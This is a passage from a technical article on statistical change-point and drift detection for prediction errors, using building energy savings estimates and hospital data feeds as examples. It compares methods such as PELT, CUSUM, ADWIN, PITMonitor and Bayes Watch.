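| CORT dissimilarity | 28 | 51 | 23 | 45% |
| Euclidean distance | 21 | 52 | 31 | 60% |
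| Raw consumption | 8 | 88 | 80 | 91% |

The clearest evidence for searching prediction errors instead of raw consumption comes from comparing the two. When run on raw consumption, PELT flagged changes caused by the weather and the school calendar as readily as the events. At the school in Chicago, it found all four event dates but flagged 32 dates in total. At four of the other buildings, it found none of the event dates.

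The advantage of CORT over the Euclidean distance is smaller and less consistent. For the Miami school, both found all four dates, but CORT raised three false flags and the Euclidean distance raised one. CORT's dates were also not very precise. With a tolerance of one day, CORT found 22 of the 31 dates and the Euclidean distance found 19. CORT found 28 with a tolerance of two days, and no more with three.

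The last column of the table shows the share of flags that were false, which ranged from 20% to 67% across the buildings. Touzani and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but that term more often means the share of ordinary days on which a method raises a flag. By that definition the rate is below 1%, since the 23 false flags fell in eight simulated years. The share of flags that are false is more useful to an engineer who has to investigate each one.

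The scoring probably overstates the number of false flags. A search that isolates a holiday flags a change on each side of it, but the scoring treats the holiday as one date and counts the second flag as false. Other features of the test favour the method. Holidays supplied 16 of the 31 dates, and an empty building on a weekday is easy to detect. Touzani and colleagues also tuned the method extensively and report the best results they could get. They chose the modified BIC penalty because it had improved accuracy in their tests. The method might well perform worse on a building outside the eight tested, and a real building would also have faulty meters and erratic occupants. Later studies have combined this kind of search with other detectors and collected events from real buildings.

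### From flagged dates to corrected savings

An engineer cannot tell from a flagged date alone what happened or whether it matters. A school that opens for part of every summer is operating routinely even if the baseline model does not account for it, and a regular holiday belongs among the model's inputs. Touzani and colleagues therefore have a person check each flag against project records or with the site, decide whether it matters, and establish the true dates. The method then automatically removes the event's days from the post-retrofit data, fits a second model to the remaining days, and uses it to estimate what the retrofitted building would have consumed without the event. Those estimates replace the removed readings, and the engineer recalculates the saving.

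In the simulations, where the true saving was known, the estimated savings were wrong by between 1 and 11.9 percentage points of the building's energy use before correction, and by at most 0.7 points afterwards. The largest error before correction was for the San Francisco office, where new lighting saved 10.8% but a fall in the number of occupants made the saving look like 22.7%. The corrected estimate was 10.2%. In the Phoenix office, extra equipment made a true saving of 5.1% look like a 3.8% increase in consumption, and the corrected estimate was a saving of 5.8%.

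These results come from a best case, as Touzani and colleagues acknowledge, because the correction used the true dates of the events. The results show that a person who knows when an event began and ended can remove most of its effect, but they don't measure what happens when the search misses an event or the person dates it wrongly. Long events are harder to correct than short ones because they leave less data for the second model. The occupancy changes in San Francisco lasted from early May to the end of the year, leaving four months of data from which to estimate the other eight. The correction may have worked there because the city's weather varies little and nothing else changed unexpectedly in the simulated building.

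### How many change points?

The number of flags depends heavily on the penalty, and recent work suggests that the standard formulas set it too low. *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 26 algorithms on 592 series with known changes, mostly recordings of human movement and industrial equipment. PELT, binary segmentation and a third method that also penalizes each change tied for first place by average rank. All three worked best with a penalty of about eight times BIC. With badly chosen settings, each could score below a baseline that always places exactly one change. A good penalty therefore mattered more on these data than an exact search.

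The comparison also suggests how much accuracy is lost when the number of changes is unknown. PELT scored 0.69 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between the detected and true segments, while an exact search given the true number of changes scored 0.78. Even the 0.69 is optimistic, because Chavelli and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same known changes on which they scored it, which an analyst with unlabelled errors cannot do. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) also found large gains from tuning such methods on software performance data, where engineers' records of real slowdowns were available to tune against.

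One likely reason for needing a higher penalty is that neighbouring errors resemble each other. The Gaussian cost treats each day as independent, but an unusual week in a building produces several similar errors in a row, which look like a short segment with its own mean. *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) illustrates the problem with global temperatures. Some analyses find a surge in the rate of warming after the well-established change around 1974. Once the model allows for a correlation of about 0.53 between successive values, the surge is no longer statistically significant and would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. A correlation of that size makes the variance of a long average about 3.3 times what it would be for independent values, so chance splits lower the cost by about 3.3 times as much as the standard penalties allow for.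 Raising the penalty corrects for this only crudely, so it is better to model the correlation directly.

A higher penalty can miss real changes. According to *Multiple change-point detection via bottom-up scanning* (2026), penalties can lead to too few detected changes when changes are frequent. Cross-validation, which picks the number of changes that best predicts held-out data, is not reliably better. *Inferring Change Points in Regression via Sample Weighting* (2026) compared it with a penalty in six simulated settings, and each method placed the changes more accurately in three. An analyst can also compare results across many penalties. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a whole range of them. A date that appears across most of the range, as day four does in the eight-day series, deserves more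 trust than one that appears only at the lowest penalties.

Engineers often already know something about the dates of changes, such as when a lease ended. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) adds this knowledge to PELT by applying the ordinary penalty near the expected dates and a higher one elsewhere. The penalty still depends only on the candidate date, so the search remains exact. Jacobs and Chen tested the method on simulated activity records, each with 13 transitions between sleep and waking. When the contrast between day and night was low, plain PELT missed 1.7 transitions per record and placed 3.4 false ones. With roughly correct expected times, Pi-Change missed 0.5 and placed almost no false ones. With expected times that were one to two hours off, it missed 1.2.

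Part of the improvement may come from higher penalties alone, since plain PELT ran with the lowest penalty that Pi-Change ever used. A higher constant penalty might also have removed many of the false change points, though it would hardly have helped find the missed ones. Pi-Change has a more basic drawback for savings estimates because it makes unexpected events harder to find, and those are the events engineers most need to detect.

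*Distribution-free inference on the number of changepoints* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) proves that, if the analyst assumes nothing about the data's distributions, no choice of penalty can show that a record contains no further changes. Neighbouring values that look alike could still come from slightly different distributions, so any upper limit on the number of changes that is always valid must be too high to be useful. A lower limit can be found by taking each possible set of change dates and shuffling the data within the segments between them. If a segment contains no change, the order of its values carries no information, so the shuffled versions should look much like the original. The lower limit is the smallest number of changes for which at least one set of dates passes this test.

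In simulations with two to five large shifts in 1,000 values, the 90% lower limit on the number of changes equalled the true number more than nine times in ten. But the simulations gave the method the possible locations of changes, one every fifty values. The method also requires that the order of values within a segment carry no information. Correlated daily errors violate this requirement, and Hore and Ramdas leave such data to future work. With suitable data, an engineer could use such a result to state that at least three changes occurred after a retrofit, but not that the savings figure is unaffected by other events.

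The penalty also limits how recent a change the search can find. Suppose the chiller retrofit comes near the end of a year's record, in steady 28°C weather. With the BIC penalty for one extra parameter, the search needs about three days of errors after the retrofit before it adds a change point. With eight times that penalty, it needs about 18 days. An engineer calculating last year's savings can wait that long, but someone using the model to buy tomorrow's electricity pays for the errors in the meantime.

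## Raising an alarm while predictions are being made

Someone who uses a model to buy electricity gets a new prediction error with each meter reading. Testing the errors as they arrive can raise an alarm sooner than searching a finished record, but it is harder. Each test can use only the readings so far, and a buyer who tests every day has 365 chances a year to raise a false alarm.

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single error exceeds three times the ordinary standard deviation. In the chiller example that limit is 120 kWh, while the retrofit lowers consumption by 80 kWh on a 30°C day. Most 30°C days after the retrofit would pass without an alarm, although consumption would be below the prediction on nearly all of them. The rule misses this pattern because it checks each day's error separately.

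### CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that accumulates evidence from one day to the next. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Here z_t is the day's prediction error divided by the ordinary standard deviation of the errors. An engineer watching for a fall in consumption reverses the sign, so that a reading below the prediction counts as positive. Most users run two scores, one for each direction.

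Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. In steady 30°C weather after the retrofit, the readings average two standard deviations below the predictions, so an average day adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the score. Starting from 0, the score rises to 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and then 6.0, so it exceeds h and triggers the alarm on the fourth day.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains why the score is more than a plain running total. A plain total of random errors wanders further from zero over time even when nothing has changed. Subtracting k each day pulls the score back down, so only a shift larger than k can keep it rising. Resetting negative scores to zero discards old evidence that the model was working, which would otherwise delay the alarm. For a shift of a given size, setting k to half that size gives the shortest average delay of any method with the same rate of false alarms.

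The usual measure of performance is the *average run length*, the average number of observations before an alarm. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, compares CUSUM with the single-error rule:

| Lasting shift in the average error (standard deviations) | Single-error rule | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
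| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and very large ones slightly slower, so engineers often run both. In Bourazas's table for a one-sided score, raising the threshold h from about 3.5 to 5.1 cuts the rate of false alarms to a fifth. By an approximation he gives, the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows only from about 7 observations to 10.

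The common settings are poorly suited to the retrofit's 13 kWh gap at 20°C. The gap is a third of a standard deviation, which is less than k, so the score tends to fall. By the same approximation, the alarm takes about 86 days on average. Lowering k to one sixth, and raising h to about 11 to keep false alarms equally rare, shortens the wait to about 55 days.

These figures assume that each error is independent of the last. Bourazas reports that if half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, a one-sided score designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38. The standard remedy is to forecast each error from the previous one and apply CUSUM to what remains. But this also removes part of the signal. After a lasting 80 kWh gap opens, the forecast soon includes 40 kWh of it, leaving only 40 kWh for CUSUM to detect.

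CUSUM also roughly dates the change, taking it to be the first observation after the score was last at zero. In the textbook chapter's worked example, the average rises by 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth of 15 observations. No single observation exceeds the three-standard-deviation limit, but CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth. The score was last at zero at the first observation, so the estimated date is the second observation, which is six too early. An engineer who needs a more accurate date can search the record again after the alarm with a method such as PELT.

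### DDM, ADWIN and KSWIN

CUSUM requires the user to know the normal average and spread of the errors beforehand. Three detectors common in machine-learning software instead estimate what is normal from the incoming data.

DDM, the drift detection method, comes from *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004). It was designed for predictions that are simply right or wrong. After i predictions, let p_i be the share that were wrong. Its standard deviation is

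s_i = √(p_i × (1 − p_i) ÷ i)

DDM stores the values of p_i and s_i from when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3 × s_min. The data between the warning and the alarm can then train a replacement model.

An energy prediction is never exactly right, so the analyst has to choose how large an error counts as wrong. Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption*, who used these detectors to trigger retraining for 35 heating and ventilation devices in German buildings, set the limit at

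mean absolute error + 1.5 × (third quartile − first quartile of the absolute errors)

If errors are normally distributed with the chiller building's standard deviation of 40 kWh, the limit is about 82 kWh. Before the retrofit, about 4% of days exceed it. After the retrofit, 36% of days exceed it in steady 28°C weather, but only 5% do at 20°C. Recording each prediction only as right or wrong discards most of the evidence of a small shift.

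DDM also gets slower as its record grows, because p_i is an average over every prediction since the start. If the share of wrong days jumps from 4% to 36% after 200 normal days, DDM takes about 17 more days to raise an alarm. After 1,000 normal days, it takes about 38.

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent values, tries dividing the window into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm if for any division the two averages differ by at least

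√[(2 ÷ m) × σ² × ln(2 ÷ δ′)] + [2 ÷ (3m)] × ln(2 ÷ δ′)

Here σ² is the variance of the window, a smaller δ′ makes the test stricter, and 1/m is the sum of the reciprocals of the two parts' lengths. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part, so the window grows while the errors are stable and shrinks when they change.

The formula assumes values between 0 and 1, so the units of the errors matter. Suppose an engineer rescales the errors so that −200 to 200 kWh becomes 0 to 1, and sets δ′ to 0.002. With 200 days of errors from before the retrofit, ADWIN would raise an alarm after about 60 days of steady 28°C weather. If the engineer left the errors in kilowatt-hours, the second term would be negligible and ADWIN would raise an alarm after about six days, but the mathematical limit on false alarms would no longer apply.

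KSWIN (Kolmogorov–Smirnov windowing) compares whole distributions instead of averages. Derzsi and colleagues applied it to the average absolute error of each day, over a window of 100 days. It compares the latest 30 values with 30 drawn at random from the other 70. For every possible value x, it finds the share of each sample at or below x. The largest difference between the two shares is d, and KSWIN raises an alarm when

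d > √(−ln(α) ÷ r)

where r is the sample size and α the significance level. With r = 30 and α = 0.005, the threshold is 0.42. If the engineer applied KSWIN to the signed errors of the chiller building in steady 28°C weather, d would typically pass the threshold once about 21 of the latest 30 days came after the retrofit. At 20°C, d would settle near 0.13 apart from random variation, well short of an alarm. Unlike a comparison of averages, KSWIN can also detect errors that become more scattered while their average stays the same.

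### Why repeated tests give false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once. Fourteen independent tests have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm, and after a year of daily tests one is almost certain. Tests that reuse earlier data are not independent, so the risk grows more slowly. It still keeps growing, because the average of a stable series, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

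Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated yes-or-no data to show how repeated checking increases errors. On average, 60% of the values were yes. They computed a lower limit for that average from the standard normal approximation, allowing it to be wrong 10% of the time. The limit met this target when they checked it once at a preset sample size. When they recomputed it as data arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the simulations.

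One correction is to divide the 10% among all future checks, giving each check a smaller share than the one before. This works, but it wastes evidence because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive tests. In the same simulations, the corrected limits were looser at every sample size than those from a method designed for continuous checking.

CUSUM also gives a false alarm eventually. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) point out in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that a long average run length delays the first false alarm on average, but still allows one to occur with probability one. An engineer who can investigate an alarm in an hour may accept a false alarm every 465 days. An energy company monitoring 1,000 buildings with the same settings would get about two a day.

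### Betting against the model's stability

An *anytime-valid* test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst checks. Analysts usually build one by imagining a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets each day that the model's errors have changed. The bets must be fair or unfavorable to the gambler if nothing has changed, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

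For example, suppose readings normally fall above and below the chiller model's predictions equally often. Each day's bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 if the reading is below the prediction and by 0.5 if it is above. The average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. A multiplier that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed is called an *e-value*.

By *Ville's inequality* (1939), the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α if nothing has changed. The analyst can therefore limit the probability of a false alarm to 5% by raising the alarm at 20 units. If more than 5% of gamblers could reach 20 units in a fair game, they could all stop there, and the average holding would be above the 1 unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair game, however long it lasts. The analyst may change the bets in response to past errors, provided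 each bet is placed before the next error arrives.

After the retrofit, about 95% of readings in steady 28°C weather fall below the prediction. If the retrofit comes on the first day of monitoring, the gambler reaches 20 units in about nine days. During a stable period, however, the gambler typically loses money, because a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so one of each leaves 0.75 of it. After 100 quiet days the gambler typically has less than a millionth of a unit, and the alarm then comes about 49 days after the retrofit instead of nine. CUSUM avoids this loss by resetting to zero, but an anytime-valid test can't give the gambler new money in the same way, because each new unit would add another chance of a false alarm.

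### Testing only for harmful changes

A model's data can change without making its predictions noticeably worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether a chosen measure of loss, such as the share of wrong answers, has risen by more than a tolerance. Statisticians call the expected loss the model's *risk*. The method has three steps:

1. Compute an upper limit, U, on the model's risk under normal conditions, using data with known outcomes that the model did not train on.
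2. As outcomes arrive in use, compute an anytime-valid lower limit, L_t, on the risk since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + tolerance.

If each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method makes no assumption about the kind of change, and one version allows the data to keep drifting. The loss must have a known maximum, though, because otherwise a single error could move the average by any amount. A user predicting electricity demand, for example, would have to cap the error counted for each prediction.

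In the office building, the average absolute error is about 32 kWh before the retrofit. Afterwards it is 34 kWh in steady 20°C weather and 68 kWh at 28°C. With a tolerance of 20 kWh, the test should raise an alarm about the retrofit in July but not in May, which is what someone buying electricity needs. An engineer measuring savings would need a smaller tolerance to detect non-routine events.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, feeding it altered images in batches of 50. They set the tolerance at a 10% increase in wrong answers and repeated each test 50 times. Some alterations did not harm the network's performance. Moving the digit within the image looked the least serious to a person, but only this alteration consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm. In a second test, the system gave a set of possible labels for each photograph.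 The loss was the share of sets that missed the correct label. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently raised the loss past the tolerance.

In simulations, a test that looks for any change in the errors behaved much the same during a slow harmless drift as during a slow harmful one, so a user could not tell from its output which drift needed attention. This is good evidence for measuring loss directly, at least when outcomes are available and the user can say how much loss is too much.

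The average risk since deployment can hide a recent failure. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases for 300 days and then in 30%, and the user tolerates an increase of five percentage points. The overall error rate doesn't pass 15% until 100 days after the change, even if the user knows each day's error rate exactly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average risk over all steps so far, which has the same drawback.

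Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the combination guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With δ = 0.05, that minimum is just 20 steps, so the user would need a much smaller δ.

### PITMonitor

A test of one loss can miss other failures. A model may become overconfident, for example, giving ranges that are too narrow even though its central predictions are as accurate as before. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents PITMonitor, an anytime-valid test for changes in *calibration*, the agreement between the probabilities a model predicts and how often the events occur. It works with models that predict a whole distribution instead of one number, and has five steps:

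1. **Transform the outcome.** Find the probability that the model gave to a value no higher than the outcome. This is the *probability integral transform*, or PIT. If the model predicts 700 kWh with a standard deviation of 40 and the meter shows 633, the PIT is about 0.05. For a perfectly calibrated model, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. **Rank it.** Find the new PIT's rank R among all t PITs so far, counting from the lowest, and compute p = (R − 1 + V) ÷ t, where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the PITs are stable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
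3. **Bet on the rank.** Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins, each starting with a count of one, and add past values of p to the counts. The e-value is 100 times the new bin's share of the total count. A bin with 3% of the count pays 3, and one with 0.5% pays 0.5.
4. **Combine the possible start dates.** Divide the gambler's initial unit among bets that start on every future day, giving 1 ÷ [t × (t + 1)] to the bet that starts on day t. Raise an alarm when the bets already running are worth 20 units in total, for a false-alarm limit of 5%.
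5. **Estimate the date of the change.** After an alarm, consider every possible split of the record. Choose the one after which the values of p give the strongest evidence of being unevenly spread.

PITMonitor ignores a constant flaw because it ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones. If a model has always predicted 50 kWh too much, its PITs are unevenly distributed, but a new PIT is still equally likely to take any rank. For the same reason, PITMonitor cannot detect a change that happened before monitoring began. If an engineer starts it the week after the chiller retrofit, all its data comes from after the change.

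The fourth step addresses the losses during quiet periods. The shares add up to 1, so the bets together still satisfy Ville's inequality. A bet that starts on day 100 has lost nothing before then, but it begins with only 1/10,100 of a unit and would have to grow 202,000-fold to raise an alarm by itself. All the bets can share one calculation, because the total M_t after day t is

M_t = e_t × (M_(t−1) + w_t)

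where e_t is the day's e-value and w_t is the share assigned to a bet starting that day.

### A test on 10,000 streams

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, a source of artificial data with changes at known points. He trained a neural network on 10,000 samples, then generated 10,000 separate streams, each with 2,500 samples before the change and 2,500 after. In the first scenario, the change was abrupt and affected the whole range of inputs. In the second, old and new data mixed for 500 samples. In the third, the change began in a small part of the input range and expanded in abrupt steps.

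The table shows the results for PITMonitor, the detectors described above and Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM. Cells with three figures give the results for the abrupt, gradual and expanding changes, in that order.

| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Runs with a detection | Mean delay (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% in each scenario | 77, 189, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% in each scenario | 27, 27, 115 |
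| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 90.0%, 22.0% | 405, 666, 2,050 |
| KSWIN | About 97% | About 3% in each scenario | 16, 172, 656 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% in each scenario | 1, 6, 70 |

Each run stopped at the first alarm, so a false alarm ruled out a detection. PITMonitor's detection rate of 96.2% and false alarm rate of 3.8% add up to 100% because it detected the change in every run without a false alarm, as did ADWIN. KSWIN's detection rate was only 3% because it had already raised a false alarm in nearly all the runs. DDM, by contrast, missed the expanding change in most runs.

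Farran ran all the rival detectors with a software library's default settings. The poor results for KSWIN and Page–Hinkley are therefore evidence against using those defaults on these data, not against the methods. A test with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step would raise an average of 12 or 13 false alarms over 2,500 steps, and a stricter setting would raise fewer. DDM was also at a disadvantage, because Farran counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the training median, which made about half the predictions "wrong" before anything changed.

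ADWIN did better than PITMonitor in every column on these data. PITMonitor's advantage is that its guarantee covers streams of any length, whereas ADWIN's 0.9% was measured over 2,500 samples. The test streams were too short to show this advantage. A user making a few thousand predictions on data like these has little reason to prefer PITMonitor unless they care about calibration itself or need to know when the change happened.

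The estimated dates were accurate for the simpler changes, with an average error of 1.2 samples for the abrupt change and 6.8 for the gradual one. For the expanding change, the average error was 1,839 samples, because PITMonitor tends to select the point where the change becomes strongest instead of where it began. An engineer who retrained the model only on data from the estimated date onwards would leave out many samples collected after the change began.

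### Seasons, improvements and long quiet periods

PITMonitor raises an alarm for any lasting change in the PITs, including an improvement. For example, repairing a faulty sensor can trigger an alarm if it makes the model's predicted ranges more accurate. Farran suggests looking at the distribution of PITs after each alarm to see whether calibration has improved or worsened.

The false-alarm guarantee also requires the PITs to be stable and independent of one another until the change. A building model that predicts slightly too much every winter and slightly too little every summer does not meet this requirement, because its PITs change with the seasons. A new season could trigger an alarm even though the building is the same. FriedmanDrift is stable before the change by design, so the 3.8% is not evidence about such data.

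A change is also harder to detect after a long quiet period, for two reasons. By then the 100 bins hold many evenly spread ranks, so new ranks alter their shares only slowly. Meanwhile, PITs from after the change join the sample used for ranking, so the evidence can fade before the gambler has won enough to raise an alarm. Suppose 100 PITs come before a change and every later one is lower than all of them. The first new PIT ranks in the bottom 1%. After 100 new ones, the next can rank anywhere in the bottom half, and after 900, anywhere in the bottom 90%.

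A fixed comparison sample prevents the fading. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses one, as do Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' test compares each new value with a reference sample collected before monitoring. Because the sample only approximates normal conditions, the test charges the gambler a fee for each bet, in proportion to the size of the bet and the uncertainty about the sample. Like PITMonitor, the test divides the initial unit among many start dates, but each bet is based only on data after its own start, so a long record without a shift does not slow the later bets.

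In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation and a reference sample of 1,000 values, an earlier fixed-sample method had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift occurred at the start, and 216 when it occurred after 4,000 observations. For the later shift, the new method detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, while the earlier method took 245. Both kept false alarms below 5%. Any test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm will inevitably detect later shifts somewhat more slowly.

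The fee makes the size of the reference sample important. With 1,000 values and 95% confidence in the sample's accuracy, the test can eventually detect a lasting gap of about 6 kWh in the chiller building. With 100 values, the gap must be about 20 kWh for any fixed bet to be expected to make money, so the 13 kWh gap at 20°C is too small. Collecting 1,000 daily errors takes nearly three years, and few buildings stay unchanged that long.

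The test can monitor any single number computed for each prediction. In an experiment, Liu and colleagues monitored the uncertainty of an image classifier's prediction for each photograph, which is available before anyone has checked what the photograph shows.

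## Monitoring without outcomes

The detectors described so far mostly compare predictions with outcomes, so they cannot raise an alarm before the outcomes arrive. For example, a gradient-boosting model at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota estimates each patient's chance of needing a palliative-care consultation within the next seven days. *Bayes Watch* (Murph, Storlie and colleagues, 2023) explains that the outcomes can be so rare that weeks or months pass before anyone can tell that the model has got worse. A monitor that uses only the inputs and the predictions can check each day's data the same evening, because the inputs arrive with every prediction.

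Monitoring without outcomes is fast, but it can only detect changes that affect the inputs, as Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would therefore miss the chiller retrofit.

### Comparing new data with a reference sample

The basic tool is a two-sample test. The analyst keeps a reference sample of inputs from a period when the model worked, collects a batch of new inputs, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two samples. For a single input variable, the analyst can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that KSWIN uses.

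Most models have many inputs, and testing each one adds chances of a false alarm, just as testing every day does. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 100 inputs, at least one p-value must fall below 0.05% to raise an alarm. The correction becomes severe for images, because even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, hardly any of which means much by itself.

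*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of condensing each image before testing whether the data have changed. The simplest uses the probabilities that the deployed classifier gives to the possible classes. This is called *black-box shift detection*, because the analyst doesn't need to know how the classifier works. Another option is a *domain classifier*, a new model trained to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than guessing on images held back from its training, the data have changed.

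The experiments used batches of handwritten digits and small photographs, altered by adding noise, rotating or enlarging the images, or removing some of the images in one class. Each test used a 5% significance level. The table gives, for three of the methods, the share of altered batches each detected, averaged over all the alterations.

| What the test used | 10 images | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
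|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Deployed classifier's probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Black-box detection did best at every sample size, probably in part because testing ten probabilities requires a much milder correction for multiple testing than testing thousands of pixels. It also adds almost no computation, since the deployed classifier already computes the probabilities. But it can miss a change in the images that doesn't affect the probabilities.

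The averages cover a wide range of results. Black-box detection found just over half of the large alterations with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to find the same share of the small ones. When only a tenth of the images in a batch were altered, the test missed a third of the changes even with 10,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers in such cases.

For a company with millions of records, a joint test of all the inputs takes a lot of computing time, because it measures the distance between two whole samples and then reshuffles the records many times to find out what distances chance produces. Tan and colleagues at American Express avoid the reshuffling. They split the data into batches, measure the distance from each batch of training data to a reference batch and to a new batch, and compare the two sets of distances with a paired t-test. If the time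 needed to compute a distance grows with the square of the sample size, splitting 5,000 records into 50 batches takes about 2,500 times less work than reshuffling the whole sample 100 times. In their simulations, the batched test detected more changes than the alternatives given the same computing time. The test works without assuming a particular distribution for the inputs, but the batches must be independent of one another, and successive days of building data would not be.

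### A hospital data feed that went flat

Input monitoring is most useful when the data themselves are faulty. At the Mayo Clinic, the units of a laboratory test had changed without the team's knowledge, and a fault had left many values missing. In response, Murph and colleagues built Bayes Watch, which sorts days into *regimes*, runs of days that a single statistical description fits. It then calculates, for each date, the probability that a new regime began then.

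Hospital records have many missing values because doctors order only the tests they think a patient needs. Bayes Watch fills in plausible values and adds a yes-or-no indicator for each input with missing values, recording whether the value was missing. It can therefore also detect changes in which values are missing. The palliative-care data had 182 variables, including these indicators.

After detecting a change, Bayes Watch ranks the variables by how much they contributed to it. One of its two rankings uses the distance between a variable's distributions before and after the change, divided by the distance for all the variables together.

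Murph and colleagues applied Bayes Watch to nearly 300,000 records from mid-May to mid-June 2020. It found one change, in early June, when the averages of many variables, including past cancers and seizure disorders, fell to zero at once. A fault had cut off the feed that supplied patients' medical histories. The software reported no error because a patient may have no history at the clinic, so every patient looked like a new one. The staff noticed the fault several days later. Murph and colleagues say that Bayes Watch would have detected it on the first day.

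That claim is plausible, but they analysed the data in retrospect, using a full month that included the days after the fault. A much simpler check, such as an alert when a variable's daily average drops to zero, might have been just as fast. Their second case would be harder to catch with a simple check. Bayes Watch dated changes to 13 and 14 February 2020, driven mainly by one type of blood-cell count and by how often troponin values were missing. Doctors order a troponin test when they suspect serious heart trouble, so the model uses the presence of a result as information. Nobody has found out why the results went missing, and the alarm alone could not show whether the clinic's patients had changed or only its records. But it identified which variables to investigate, which a rise in prediction errors would not have done.

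Bayes Watch treats every record as independent, although the June data averaged 37 records per patient. A large change can also hide smaller ones, so Murph and colleagues recommend running the method again on the data after a detected change.

### Changes that do no harm

The main objection to monitoring inputs is that many changes in them don't affect the accuracy of the predictions. Rabanser and colleagues found this with photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. They used one half of the viewing angles as the reference sample and the other half as new data. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference has no practical effect,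 but a test on the sixes gave a p-value below one in a billion.

Suppose an engineer monitors a model of an office building by comparing July's temperatures with a reference sample covering the whole year. The test will raise an alarm because nearly all the July days are warmer than usual. If the engineer fitted the model to a full year of data, the alarm is pointless, since the model is exactly right in July. The alarm is badly needed if the engineer used only winter data, because that model leaves out cooling. The temperatures are the same in both cases, so a test of the temperatures alone cannot tell them apart.

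One remedy is to obtain outcomes for the new cases that least resemble the old ones and check the model's accuracy on those. When no outcomes are available, the monitor has to take into account what the model learned.

### Disagreement between models

The chiller was off all winter, so models of the office that add 0, 20 or 40 kWh for each degree above 18°C all fit the winter data perfectly. They agree on every winter day, but on a 28°C day they predict 500, 700 and 900 kWh. This disagreement shows, without a meter reading, that the winter data can't determine how much energy the office uses on hot days. A full year of data would rule out the first and third models, and the models that still fit would agree in July.

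After the chiller retrofit, the models fitted to a full year would still all predict 700 kWh, and they would all be wrong. Disagreement among models can therefore reveal an input shift to conditions unlike the training data, but not a relationship change under familiar conditions.

A simple approach is to train a second model to imitate the deployed one and track how closely their predictions match. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) did this in *STUDD*, passing the imitation errors to an ordinary change detector such as Page–Hinkley. However, because the second model is trained to imitate the first, both may make the same mistake on unfamiliar data.

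Detectron, introduced by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trains models to disagree on purpose. For a batch of 50 new cases, it works as follows:

1. Record the deployed classifier's predictions for the 50 cases.
2. Train a new classifier of the same type on the original training data, and also reward it for contradicting the deployed classifier on the new cases. Each contradiction has a weight of 1/51, so contradicting all 50 predictions is worth less than getting one more training case right.
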